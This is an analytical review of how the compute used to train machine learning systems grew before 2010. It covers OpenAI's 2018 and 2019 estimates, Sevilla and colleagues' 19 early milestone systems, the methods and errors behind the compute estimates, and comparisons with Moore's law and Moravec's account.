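# Training compute in machine learning before deep learning, 1952 to 2010

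## Measuring training compute, and the first estimate of a slow early era (2018 to 2019)

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, gave the name Pre Deep Learning Era to the years from 1952 to 2010 in the history of machine learning, in which programs improve at a task by fitting themselves to data. They collected 123 well-known systems, which they call milestone models, and estimated how much computation it took to train each one. In the Pre Deep Learning Era that amount doubled roughly every 20 months, about as fast as computers improved. In the Deep Learning Era that followed, neural networks with many layers became the dominant method and the doubling time fell to about six months. From late 2015 a few companies trained systems with far more computation, and Sevilla and colleagues tentatively treat those systems as a separate trend,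 the Large-Scale Era.

The contrast between a slow early period and a fast modern one had been drawn before their paper, however, in a 2018 blog post and a short 2019 addendum, both based on very few systems.

### What the number counts

The systems behind those first estimates are neural networks. A neural network has adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for good values for them. Usually, the program takes an example from the data, such as a picture of a handwritten digit, and computes an answer (the forward pass). It then works back through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass) and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. A training run repeats this for every example, usually many times over. Going through all the examples once is called an epoch.

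Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in such a run. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research organisation that now publishes the 2022 paper, puts the backward pass at about twice the cost of the forward pass. That gives a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 3 × operations per forward pass × number of examples × number of epochs

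The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or one multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of work, whereas FLOP per second measures speed. OpenAI, which published the 2018 post, prefers a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations per second, or about 10^20 FLOP. Like the kilowatt-hour, it multiplies a rate by a time. It suits modern systems much better than old ones, since the 2022 trend line starts in 1952 at only about 3 × 10^4 FLOP.

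Training compute covers only the final training run. Researchers often train a system several times to choose settings such as the number of layers, but they seldom report those earlier runs. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the paper, gives this lack of information as the main reason for leaving them out. Training compute therefore understates the total compute a project used, by an unknown factor.

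OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the blog post that began this line of work, names algorithms, data and compute as the drivers of progress in AI. Researchers track compute largely for convenience, since it is the only one of the three that is easy to put on a single scale, and additions and multiplications can be counted for systems from the 1950s to the present. Data may be a collection of labelled photographs or a game simulator, and there is no obvious way to add one to the other. Progress in algorithms is even harder to measure. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* found that the compute needed to match one 2012 image-recognition system halved about every 16 months, but this method needs a fixed task to which researchers keep returning, and no such task spans the whole period.

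Compute is an input, and a large amount of it doesn't guarantee good performance. The 2018 post acknowledges that massive compute sometimes only exposes the shortcomings of current algorithms. But it argues that within many domains more compute seems to lead predictably to better performance, and that the compute used to train a single model is a better guide to the power of the best models than the speed of one chip or the size of the largest data centre.

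### Moore's law and doubling times

Growth in compute is usually compared with Moore's law, which began as an extrapolation from five points. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Gordon Moore, then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through the number of components on the most economical integrated circuits from 1959 to 1964. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) estimated that the number was roughly doubling every year and expected this to continue for at least a decade. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) found that the yearly doubling had held, but thought that designers were running out of clever ways to pack components together. He expected doubling to slow to about every two years by the end of the decade.

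That two-year figure is the modern form of Moore's law, which strictly concerns the number of components on a chip. People often restate it as a doubling of computer performance every two years, and this looser version is the relevant one for comparisons with training compute. The doubling time given for it also varies. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quoted OpenAI's post a day after it appeared, when the post gave Moore's law a doubling time of 18 months. The later text of the post gives two years.

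To get a doubling time from data, researchers plot the logarithm of compute against publication date and fit a straight line. The slope *s* of that line is in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, so compute after *t* years has grown by a factor of 10^(*st*). It has doubled when *st* equals the base-10 logarithm of 2, which is about 0.301. Hence:

doubling time in months = 12 × 0.301 / *s*

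A two-year doubling time corresponds to a slope of 0.15, or growth of about 41% a year. Because doubling time is inversely proportional to slope, a small difference in slope changes the doubling time much more on a shallow line than on a steep one. For example, a slope of 0.15 gives 24 months, and a slope of 0.20 gives 18. Estimates for the early era can therefore differ by several months and still describe nearly the same line.

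### The 2018 estimate

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published the OpenAI post in May 2018. They chose results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information to estimate that compute. Fifteen systems met these criteria. The earliest was AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won the ImageNet competition in September 2012, and the one that used the most compute was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play the board game Go.

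Amodei and Hernandez counted operations from the design of the network where they could. Otherwise they multiplied the training time by the number and speed of the chips, assuming that the chips ran at about a third of their theoretical peak. For AlexNet, counting operations gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, and the hardware method (two graphics processors running for five to six days) gave 0.0058. The two estimates differ by about 7%, well within the factor of two to three that they aimed for.

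Their fitted line had a doubling time of 3.4 months. Training compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, whereas doubling every two years would have increased it sevenfold. Better chips explained part of this growth. In their account, the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

The figure has held up fairly well for the period it covered. Sevilla and colleagues fitted 31 systems from AlexNet to the end of 2017 and got a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 6.2. But the figure was a poor guide to the years that followed. Epoch AI later put growth since 2010 at 4.4 times a year, which is a doubling time of between five and six months. The figure came from a small sample, and small samples from earlier decades are probably also unreliable guides to the longer trend.

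The 2018 post contains almost nothing about those earlier decades. Amodei and Hernandez divided the history into four periods, three of them within the six years after 2012. The other covered everything before 2012, and their only remark about it was that machine learning researchers rarely used graphics processors (GPUs, chips that perform many operations at once), which would have made any of the fifteen results hard to achieve. They gave no data points for that period, so the post did not show whether the rapid growth was new or had been going on for half a century.

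### The 2019 addendum

In November 2019 Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI answered that question in an addendum to the post. They added older results, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network that they date to 1959. Their chart labels eleven systems from before AlexNet, although Sevilla and colleagues count ten added papers. The systems include NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text; ALVINN, which steered a vehicle; TD-Gammon, which played backgammon; and LeNet-5, which read handwritten digits.

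Sastry and colleagues saw two eras in the combined data. From 1959 to 2012, training compute doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. From 2012, it doubled every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years multiplies compute by about a hundred million over those 53 years, an increase that takes seven and a half years at the 3.4-month rate.

They acknowledged that the older data was less reliable, because computer designs varied a good deal in those decades and many papers left out details of the machines. They therefore aimed only for the right order of magnitude for older systems, but for accuracy within a factor of two to three for newer ones.

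Large errors in individual compute estimates change the long-run doubling time only modestly. If the estimate for the perceptron were wrong by a factor of ten, a line drawn between the two ends of the period, which spans 53 years and eight orders of magnitude, would give a doubling time of about 21 or 27 months instead of 24. Crude estimates are therefore good enough to distinguish a doubling time of two years from one of a few months, but not to show whether growth kept pace with Moore's law or ran slightly ahead of it or behind.

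A more serious weakness is that the early end of the line depends on a single system, the perceptron. The next system on the chart, NETtalk, came about a quarter of a century later, in the mid-1980s, and six of the eleven date from 1998 or later.

That gap matters for the addendum's claim about "AI winters", the periods in which funding and interest collapsed. Histories of AI usually describe a cycle of booms and busts, but Sastry and colleagues did not see this pattern in training compute, and concluded that winters and periods of excitement had only a small effect on it. However, the 1970s downturn falls wholly inside the gap, so the data could not have shown a dip then even if one occurred. Their count also leaves out expert systems, which applied rules written by hand instead of learning from data. These systems attracted much of the investment in the early era, but a boom in them would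 not appear in a chart of training runs. The evidence seems compatible with either a small or a fairly large effect of the winters.

In the addendum, Sastry and colleagues tentatively attributed the slow growth to a combination of limits on how much compute researchers could use for such results and on their willingness to spend on bigger experiments. They thought it difficult to draw a strong conclusion from their data alone. In a footnote, they pointed readers to an account of the period by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

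In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that the power available to AI programs "barely budged" from one million instructions per second between 1960 and 1990, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful. He attributed this to funding. The first AI centres had the largest machines of their day, but as funding shrank and the number of research groups grew, each group bought cheaper computers, which cancelled out the gains in speed. In the early 1980s many groups bought $100,000 machines that were about as fast as the earlier ones that had cost millions, and by 1990 the same speed cost $1,000. After that, the power available to individual programs doubled every year, reaching 500 million instructions per second by 1998.

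Moravec's account, flat for thirty years and then doubling yearly, differs greatly from a steady doubling every two years. The two can be partly reconciled, because training compute is speed multiplied by time. Doubling every two years from 1960 to 1990 means an increase of about 33,000-fold, which at constant speed would require a one-minute run to become a three-week run. Some of that lengthening probably happened, since a researcher can leave a personal workstation running in a way that users of a shared machine cannot. Famous results may also have come from better equipment than the typical laboratory had; Moravec himself makes an exception for computer chess, where manufacturers lent their best machines. Still, the addendum's straight line spans his entire flat period with hardly any data points before the mid-1980s, so it gives little reason to prefer steady growth to his version.

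### What was still open in 2022

When Sevilla and colleagues took up the subject, the case for a slow early era was based on ten or eleven old systems and a round-number estimate of the doubling time. There was little doubt that training compute had grown more slowly before 2012 than after, but it was uncertain exactly how fast it had grown and whether the rate had been constant.

The end date also came from the earlier chart. Amodei and Hernandez had started it with AlexNet, and Sastry and colleagues extended it backwards from there, which put the boundary between the eras in 2012, without reporting a test of any other year. AlexNet is a common choice for the start of deep learning, but other researchers had trained neural networks on graphics processors several years before it.

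## The 19 systems and how their compute was estimated

Of the 123 systems in Sevilla and colleagues' dataset, 19 date from before 2010. Those 19 are nearly twice as many early systems as the 2019 addendum included, but still only about one for every three years of the era. The doubling time therefore depends heavily on which systems they chose and how well they estimated the compute of each.

### The selection rules

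Sevilla and colleagues counted a system as a milestone if it had an explicit learning component and experimental results, advanced the state of the art, and showed at least one sign of notability: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, a particularly important advance, or use in a notable setting. Where two papers described the same system, they left out the less influential one. They looked for candidates in literature reviews, historical accounts, earlier datasets and the most cited papers of leading conferences, and took suggestions from individuals.

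Citations and historical importance build up over time, so an old system can qualify because later researchers developed its idea, even if the original experiment was tiny.

The references of the 2022 paper give a good idea of which systems passed. Leaving aside a few papers that it cites only for the history of deep learning, they cover exactly 19 learning systems from before 2010. Five of these date from 1960 or earlier:

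- Theseus, a mechanical mouse built by Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, which learned its way through a maze
- the perceptron
- Pandemonium, a pattern recogniser that Epoch AI lists with Morse code as its task
- Arthur Samuel's checkers program
- ADALINE, a very small neural network from Stanford

The only system from the next 25 years is the Neocognitron of 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima's network for recognising visual patterns. Five systems date from 1986 to 1992: the network in the paper that popularised backpropagation (training with a backward pass), a system from Bell Laboratories that read handwritten digits, NETtalk, ALVINN, and TD-Gammon. The other eight date from 1997 to 2009. They include LSTM (a network designed to remember information over long sequences), LeNet-5, the Viola–Jones face detector, an early neural language model, and a deep belief network that Stanford researchers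 trained on GPUs.

This reconstruction is probably right, although Epoch AI now dates Theseus to 1950, which doesn't fit an era that starts in 1952.

Epoch AI publishes compute figures for most of the 19 systems, though not for ALVINN. The table gives nine of the current figures, some of which may differ from those in the 2022 dataset.

| System | Year | Task | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
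| Theseus | 1950 | Finding a way through a maze | 40 |
| Perceptron Mark I | 1957 | Recognising patterns | 6.9 × 10^5 |
| Samuel's program | 1959 | Playing checkers | 4.3 × 10^8 |
| ADALINE | 1960 | Recognising patterns | 6.6 × 10^3 |
| Neocognitron | 1980 | Recognising patterns | 2.7 × 10^8 |
| NETtalk | 1987 | Pronouncing English text | 2.8 × 10^10 |
| Bell Laboratories digit reader | 1989 | Reading zip codes | 1.5 × 10^12 |
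| TD-Gammon | 1992 | Playing backgammon | 1.8 × 10^13 |
| GPU-trained belief network | 2009 | Learning features from unlabelled data | 1.0 × 10^15 |

Training compute clearly rose over the period, but individual systems are scattered widely around the trend. Samuel's program used about 65,000 times as much compute as ADALINE, which came a year later, and more than the Neocognitron, which came two decades later. LeNet-5 (1998) used 2.8 × 10^12 FLOP, less than a sixth as much as TD-Gammon (1992). Much of this scatter is probably real, since researchers were working on very different problems and few were trying to use as much compute as possible.

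### Two ways to estimate compute

Researchers before 2010 hardly ever reported training compute, so Sevilla and colleagues estimated it from other details, using the two methods from OpenAI's 2018 post.

The first is to count operations. In a neural network, each connection carries a number from one unit to another, multiplies it by a weight and adds it to a running total. That is one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about two operations per connection. The earlier rule of thumb then becomes:

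training compute ≈ 6 × connections × examples × epochs

Compute estimates often use the number of parameters in place of the number of connections. For convolutional networks, which include the digit reader and LeNet-5, this gives a figure that is much too low. These networks apply the same small set of weights at many positions in an image, so they have far fewer parameters than connections.

The formula also assumes that the system learned by backpropagation. Most of the systems from before 1986 did not, and neither did the Viola–Jones detector, which combines many simple rules. The alternatives for these systems are to count operations from a description of the learning procedure or to use the second method, which multiplies training time by the hardware's peak speed and utilisation.

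Utilisation is the share of a processor's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is below 100% partly because processors spend time waiting for data from memory.

The estimate for Samuel's program seems to use the second method. Samuel reported that the program learned to play well in eight to ten hours on an IBM 704, which could do about 12,000 floating-point additions per second. Ten hours at that speed is 4.3 × 10^8 operations, the same figure as in the table. If this is how Epoch AI got it, the estimate assumes full utilisation and treats a program that mostly compared board positions as if it did floating-point additions throughout.

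Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database, recommends counting operations where there is enough information, since utilisation is usually a guess. It says counting is often useful for older research, where hardware details may be unavailable. In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues often assumed a utilisation of 10%, while the guide to estimation that Epoch AI publishes suggests 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. This choice alone can change an estimate by a factor of three or four. Sevilla and colleagues also often guessed the GPU model from the year of publication if a paper did not name it. The guide's table of typical hardware speeds begins in 2012, so it does not cover the early era.

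### A worked example: the 1989 digit reader

LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, trained a convolutional network to read digits from envelopes. It had 64,660 connections, and they went through a training set of 7,291 images 23 times. The first method then gives:

operations per forward pass = 64,660 × 2 ≈ 129,000

operations per image, with the backward pass = 129,000 × 3 ≈ 388,000

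images shown in total = 7,291 × 23 = 167,693

training compute ≈ 388,000 × 167,693 ≈ 6.5 × 10^10 FLOP

Epoch AI's figure is 1.5 × 10^12, which is 23 times as high. Most likely, someone mistook 167,693 for the size of the training set and multiplied it by the 23 passes, which it already included.

A neighbouring entry also suggests that the figure is too high. Epoch AI lists a second digit reader from the same company, presented in November 1989, at 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP. That system had a larger training set, of 9,840 images, yet its figure is only about an eighth as large.

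The hardware gives a rough independent check. According to Creative Strategies' *Robots That See, Part 1*, training took three days on a Sun workstation with a 16.67 MHz processor. That is about 4.3 × 10^12 clock cycles. Epoch AI's figure would require one floating-point operation every three cycles throughout, while the lower figure would require one every 66. The lower figure is more plausible because workstations of that time usually needed several cycles for each floating-point operation, and the program also used cycles for other work.

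The high figure may instead come from the hardware method, since assuming one operation per cycle and 35% utilisation would also give 1.5 × 10^12. In that case, the assumed speed was probably too high.

The correction greatly changes some comparisons. On Epoch AI's figures, LeNet-5 used less than twice as much compute as the digit reader had nine years earlier. With the lower count for the digit reader, the increase is about 43-fold. The correction hardly affects the long-run doubling time, because 1989 is close to the average date of the 19 systems, and moving a point near the middle of a fitted line shifts the line up or down without tilting it much. The same mistake in a system from 1957 or 2009 would affect the doubling time more.

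### How large the errors might be

Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be accurate to within a factor of about two. To account for this when they calculated the uncertainty of their trends, they multiplied each estimate by a random number between one half and two.

This allowance seems too small for the early systems. Epoch AI based it on a few systems for which it could use both methods, and reports that the two results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. Its guide describes the second method in terms of GPU time, so the comparison probably involved modern systems with well-documented hardware. OpenAI had aimed only for the right order of magnitude with its older systems, and the digit reader's figure appears to be wrong by more than that.

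Sevilla and colleagues pointed out that their calculations were open to inspection and that people had suggested few corrections since the dataset became public. This is some reassurance, but probably less for old systems than for famous recent ones, because not many readers will check the arithmetic behind a network from 1989.

Epoch AI has since adopted wider margins. Epoch AI now gives each entry one of three grades, each of which is meant as a 90% confidence interval:

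- Confident: within a factor of 3
- Likely: within a factor of 10
- Speculative: within a factor of about 31

An estimate is Confident if the source reports all the inputs or leaves only small assumptions to make. It is Speculative if it rests almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported quantities such as training time. By these rules the digit reader would qualify as Confident, since the numbers of connections, images and passes are all recorded. The grades cover uncertainty about the inputs but not mistakes in the calculation. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a grade describes the most uncertain of three values (compute, parameters and training set size), so a low grade does not always mean that the compute figure is poor.

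What counts as an operation also varies among the systems. Epoch AI notes that some older systems worked with integers, and it records integer operations in place of floating-point ones, without adjusting for precision. Theseus used telephone relays as its memory, so its 40 "FLOP" were presumably relay operations. The Mark I perceptron stored its weights in potentiometers turned by electric motors. An operation count for such a machine is an estimate of the arithmetic a digital computer would need to do the same job. This convention is reasonable, but it makes the first few points on the chart less comparable with the rest than a factor of two would imply.

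The choice of version can matter even more. Epoch AI lists a 1957 perceptron at 6.9 × 10^5 FLOP and a 1960 one at 7.2 × 10^8, about a thousand times as much. It also lists two versions of the 2003 neural language model, trained on different collections of text, whose figures differ by a factor of 13. There is no obviously correct version to use for someone who wants one data point per milestone.

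Uncertain dates matter much less. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* sets the date to 1 July when only the year of publication is known. That can be wrong by up to six months, which is equivalent to an error of about 23% in compute on a trend that doubles every 20 months.

### Which systems are missing

When the paper came out, one reader objected online that a slightly different sample of papers could lead to very different conclusions. Sevilla replied that covering every milestone system was not feasible and the dataset was obviously biased in many ways, but that varying the excluded papers had not significantly changed the results.

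The objection was mainly about the Large-Scale Era, and the reply is little help with the early era. The five excluded systems used unusually little compute compared with others published within a year and a half of them. Sevilla and colleagues say that such systems often came from fairly new research areas, such as poker and the card game Hanabi. For most of the period before 1986, there were no other systems close enough in time for such a comparison. Varying these exclusions is therefore little guide to how the results would change with a different set of systems from the 1960s.

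In an appendix to the paper, Sevilla and colleagues expected a larger sample to contain more of the less-cited papers, which tend to describe experiments that used less compute. Adding such papers evenly across the decades would lower the whole trend line without changing its slope. But obscure early papers are harder to find than recent ones, so a larger sample would lower the later part of the line more than the earlier part and slightly lengthen the doubling time for the Pre Deep Learning Era.

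If its premises hold, this argument is right about the direction of the effect, and the effect would be small. The fitted line rises from 3 × 10^4 to 2 × 10^14 FLOP over 58 years. If its final value were ten times lower, the doubling time would increase from about 21 months to about 24.

According to the same appendix, a bias towards large, recent, notable systems makes the estimated doubling times longer. That may be true of the years after 2015, when the largest systems grew more slowly than the others. In the early era, however, too many large systems near the end would make the line steeper and the doubling time shorter.

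Old papers do seem to be harder to find. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* describes its coverage of systems before 2010 as "quite sparse", with 215 models from before that year and 3,306 from after it. Epoch AI took the older models from textbooks and reviews and did not search systematically. About 60 of the systems from before 2010 have compute figures in Epoch AI's published table, and only 11 of those date from before 1980.

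The other premise, that less-cited papers used less compute, is much more doubtful for this period. The 1986 backpropagation paper is among the most influential in the field, but Epoch AI estimates that training its network took only 6.7 × 10^8 FLOP. A much less famous network from 1987, designed to recognise patterns anywhere in an image, used about 27 times as much. Citations may be a good guide to compute when the best-known results come from the richest laboratories, but in the 1980s researchers could demonstrate an important idea on a toy problem.

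The larger table suggests that more systems would fall on both sides of the line. Some of the later additions used very little compute, such as a 1994 network trained with 8.1 × 10^7 FLOP, less than a fifth of what Samuel's program used in 1959. Others used a lot for their time, including a neural language model from 2000 trained with 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP, about six times as much as the GPU-trained belief network of 2009.

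The most striking additions are two language models from June 2007, which Epoch AI lists as KN-LM and SB-LM. Epoch AI doesn't name an organisation for them, but the names and date match the models that Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google built for machine translation. It estimates their training compute at 7.7 × 10^17 and 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. The larger figure is about three times its estimate for AlexNet, which came five years later, and 7,000 times the level the 2022 trend line reaches at the end of the early era.

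The 2022 paper cites no paper on these models, although they seem to be the kind of system its rules were meant to include. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged a bias towards academic publications, because companies release less information about their commercial systems, but Google had published this work.

The Google models could reasonably be left out. They predicted words from counts of how often short sequences occurred in a huge collection of text. Building them mostly involved counting and sorting, with little of the repeated adjustment that takes up most of the compute in neural network training. Epoch AI lists 400 and 1,500 processors for the two models, so its compute figures probably come from machine time and may reflect what the computers could have done more than the arithmetic they actually did.

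But if the models do count, including them shifts the trend in the opposite direction from including the obscure papers. A rough calculation with the reconstructed list of 19 suggests that adding just the larger model would shorten the fitted doubling time by one or two months.

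## The 20-month doubling time and the comparison with Moore's law

Sevilla and colleagues summarised the whole early era by fitting one straight line to 19 widely scattered points. The line implies a doubling time of 21.3 months, which is close to Moore's law. However, this estimate has a large uncertainty, and the period it covers includes about 27 years in which training compute may hardly have grown.

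### Fitting the line

A log-linear fit like this one usually minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Because the vertical scale is logarithmic, a system that used ten times the compute the line predicts is as far from the line as one that used a tenth of it.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap of 1,000 samples. Each sample consists of 19 systems drawn at random from the original 19, with each system returned to the pool before the next draw. Some systems therefore appear more than once in a sample, while about seven on average don't appear at all. Fitting a line to each sample gives a doubling time, and the middle 95% of the 1,000 doubling times form the confidence interval.

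The random adjustment of each compute estimate, by a factor between 1/2 and 2, barely changes the width of the confidence interval for the early era. By a rough calculation from the reconstructed list of 19 systems, a typical system lies a factor of 60 above or below the fitted line, so another factor of two widens the interval by less than 1%. A random factor of up to ten in either direction would widen it by only about 5%. Errors would matter more if the estimates at one end of the period were mostly too high or mostly too low, and a bootstrap cannot detect errors of that kind.

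They excluded as low outliers any system more than two standard deviations below the average for systems published within 18 months of it (two years, according to a table caption).

This test has little data to use when a system has only one or two neighbours. If the average and standard deviation include the system itself, a group needs at least six members before any of them can fail. The test seems to have worked this way, because ADALINE apparently stayed in the dataset although its two nearest neighbours, Samuel's program and Pandemonium, each used more than 60,000 times as much compute. In the reconstructed list, no group before 2009 has six members, so the test probably could not have removed any system from the early era.

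### The results

For the 19 systems, the doubling time is 21.3 months, with a 95% interval from 17.0 to 29.3. The R² of the fit is 0.77, which means that the line accounts for 77% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. The main figure is easy to check from the two ends of the line:

growth from 3 × 10^4 to 2 × 10^14 FLOP ≈ 9.8 orders of magnitude

slope = 9.8 / 58 years ≈ 0.17 orders of magnitude per year

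annual growth = 10^0.17 ≈ 1.48 times

doubling time = 12 × 0.301 / 0.17 ≈ 21.3 months

The interval also looks about right. The standard formula for the uncertainty of a slope, which here needs only the R² and the number of points, gives 16.6 to 29.6 months. Another table in the paper gives 16.2 to 31.3 months for what appears to be the same fit. Bootstrap results vary from run to run, but the difference between the paper's two intervals is rather large for 1,000 samples, so some detail of the procedure may have changed.

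Because growth compounds, the two ends of the 17-to-29-month interval imply very different increases in compute over 58 years. Doubling every 29.3 months multiplies compute by about 14 million, whereas doubling every 17.0 months multiplies it by about 2 trillion.

Leaving out a single system can also change the result. On the reconstructed list, with Epoch AI's current figures, the doubling time is about 21 months. Excluding Theseus, a relay-operated mouse that may not count as machine learning, would lengthen it to about 24 months, while excluding Samuel's program instead would shorten it to about 20.

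Sevilla and colleagues ran a second fit on the ten record-setting systems, those that used more compute than any system before them. The doubling time was 19.9 months, with an interval from 14.4 to 30.4 months and an R² of 0.83. This only weakly confirms the first fit, because the ten are a subset of the same 19 systems and their compute must rise over time, since each exceeds the one before. Sevilla and colleagues advise against relying on fits to record-setters, which a few outliers can dominate.

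The paper gives the early doubling time as roughly 20 months in the abstract, 21.3 in the tables and 18 in the conclusion. The 20 is probably a rounded figure, and Sevilla and colleagues also use it in their online summary. The 18 likely comes from rounding the slope. The tables round it from 0.17 to 0.2 orders of magnitude per year, and a slope of exactly 0.2 gives 18 months, though the paper doesn't confirm that this is the source. All three figures are well inside the interval, but 21.3 is the one that comes from the data. Over the whole era, doubling every 18 months would produce about 60 times as much growth as doubling every 21.3 months.

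### Which Moore's law?

Sevilla and colleagues compare the early trend with a two-year doubling of transistor density. Their interval for the doubling time excludes Moore's original 12 months but includes both two years and 18 months, the other common figure for Moore's law, so the data are consistent with either.

Transistor density may also not be the right comparison. Extra transistors don't speed up a processor in any fixed proportion, and a faster computer may cost more or less than the one it replaces. Computer speed and computation per dollar are more relevant to training compute.

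*The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture and Chip Design* (Dean, 2019) gives a doubling time for processor speed of 1.5 years from 1985 to 2003 and two years from 2003 to 2010. A textbook by Hennessy and Patterson puts growth in speed at about 25% a year until the mid-1980s (a doubling time of 37 months) and about 52% a year afterwards (20 months).

A longer series comes from the economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*. Nordhaus measured how fast computers performed standard tasks and what the computation cost after inflation, and took the median machine of each decade. His growth rates convert into these doubling times:

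| Median machines compared | Speed (months) | Computation per dollar (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s to 1960s | 19 | 19 |
| 1960s to 1970s | 33 | 27 |
| 1970s to 1980s | 105 | 29 |
| 1980s to 1990s | 15 | 11 |
| 1990s to 2000–2006 | 23 | 14 |
| Whole period | 25 | 18 |

Over the whole period, the speed of the median computer doubled about every 25 months and computation per dollar about every 18 months. Training compute doubled every 21.3 months, between the two. Its long-run average growth therefore matches that of hardware about as closely as such rough data allows.

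The comparison with Moore's law is much less convincing decade by decade. Hardware improved slowly in the 1960s and 1970s and quickly in the 1980s and 1990s. An earlier version of Nordhaus's series, described in AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, shows a similar pattern, with growth under 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% from 1980. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* argues more generally that hardware measures improve faster than exponentially over long enough periods. If that is right, a constant doubling time only approximates hardware progress too, and the two averages can agree even if the underlying curves have different shapes.

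### What a match would imply

If faster hardware explains all of the growth in training compute, the number of machine-hours needed to train a milestone system must have stayed roughly constant from 1955 to 2005.

On the central estimates, training compute doubled every 21.3 months and computer speed every 25, so machine time would have grown about 30-fold in 58 years, for example from ten hours to about two weeks. The two ends of the interval give results from a 15-fold fall to a 10,000-fold rise. The data are therefore compatible with constant machine time, as well as with a large change in either direction.

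Computation per dollar doubled faster than training compute, so the central estimates imply that the computing cost of a milestone system fell about a hundredfold after inflation. This figure is very uncertain, but it fits what is known about the machines. Samuel used an IBM 704, which Moravec compares in cost to a 1990s supercomputer, while the 1989 digit reader needed three days on a type of workstation that had cost about $10,000 a few years earlier.

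Other fields increased their computing power faster than hardware improved. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) finds that designers in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration spent heavily to do this. Computing power grows in step with hardware improvements only while budgets stay about the same. The slow early growth in training compute therefore seems to reflect how little people were willing to spend, as OpenAI had suggested, as well as how fast chips improved.

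### Moravec's flat decades

Moravec's evidence for a flat period from 1960 to 1990 is the speed of successive machines, which he rates in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). The IBM 704 and the PDP-6 of the 1960s each provided "a good fraction" of one MIPS. The PDP-10, the standard AI machine of the 1970s, provided just under one, and the Vax and Sun-3 of the 1980s provided about one. His chart shows between 0.1 and 1 MIPS in 1960, which allows for up to a tenfold increase over the three decades, or one doubling every nine years.

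In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether this argument was about the typical researcher's computer or the most powerful one that any AI researcher could use. If it was about the most powerful one, Moravec needed evidence about the best machines, such as the Connection Machine, a parallel computer that Hanson believed AI researchers had used before 1990. Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a supercomputer and that the few Connection Machines in AI laboratories were little used. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on one and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, while his desktop computer provided 20 MIPS.

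Hanson's question matters here because milestone systems are exceptional by definition and may have run on exceptional machines. If so, their compute should have grown more than the computing power available to Moravec's typical laboratory.

For most of the period, training compute grew much more slowly than the fitted doubling time of 21.3 months implies. In Epoch AI's current table, which has more early systems than the 2022 paper, the 1960 perceptron used 7.2 × 10^8 FLOP, and no later system exceeds that figure until NETtalk in June 1987. Doubling every 21.3 months would have multiplied compute by about 40,000 in that time. The median also grew slowly, from about 5 × 10^7 FLOP for the eight systems with compute figures from 1959 to 1966 to about 3.5 × 10^8 FLOP for the four from 1980 to 1986. This is a sevenfold increase, while the fitted line rises several thousandfold.

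The distances from the fitted line follow the same pattern. Samuel's program is nearly 800 times above the line in 1959, the backpropagation network is about 34 times below it in 1986, and TD-Gammon is about 90 times above it in 1992. Fitting a single line to a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise would leave errors like these. ADALINE, more than 100 times below the line in 1960, is an exception.

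Samuel's program and the digit reader, which came 30 years apart, allow a more direct comparison of machines. By the corrected count, the digit reader's workstation did about 250,000 operations per second, roughly 20 times the IBM 704's 12,000 or so. The increase was somewhat larger if Samuel's program ran below the machine's peak speed. It is more than Moravec's chart shows, but far less than the 100,000-fold growth he gives for computers in general.

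Training compute jumped after 1986, a few years before 1990, when Hans Moravec says the freeze in the computing power available to AI programs ended. This is not much of a problem for his account, because a computer doing a million operations per second performs about 2.6 × 10^12 in a month, and every system before TD-Gammon in Epoch AI's table used less than that. Researchers could have trained NETtalk and the digit reader on machines little faster than the old ones by running them for hours or days. TD-Gammon would have needed about seven months at that speed, so it probably depended on the faster computers of the 1990s.

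The growth rate after that depends on which systems are counted, because there are so few that adding one can make slow growth look fast. In *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later version of Moravec's chart, the yearly doubling continues to 1,000 MIPS in 2000. Between TD-Gammon in 1992 and the GPU-trained belief network of 2009, both probably among the original 19, compute doubled only about every 35 months. But the larger table also includes the neural language model from 2000, and between TD-Gammon and that model, compute doubled almost exactly every 12 months.

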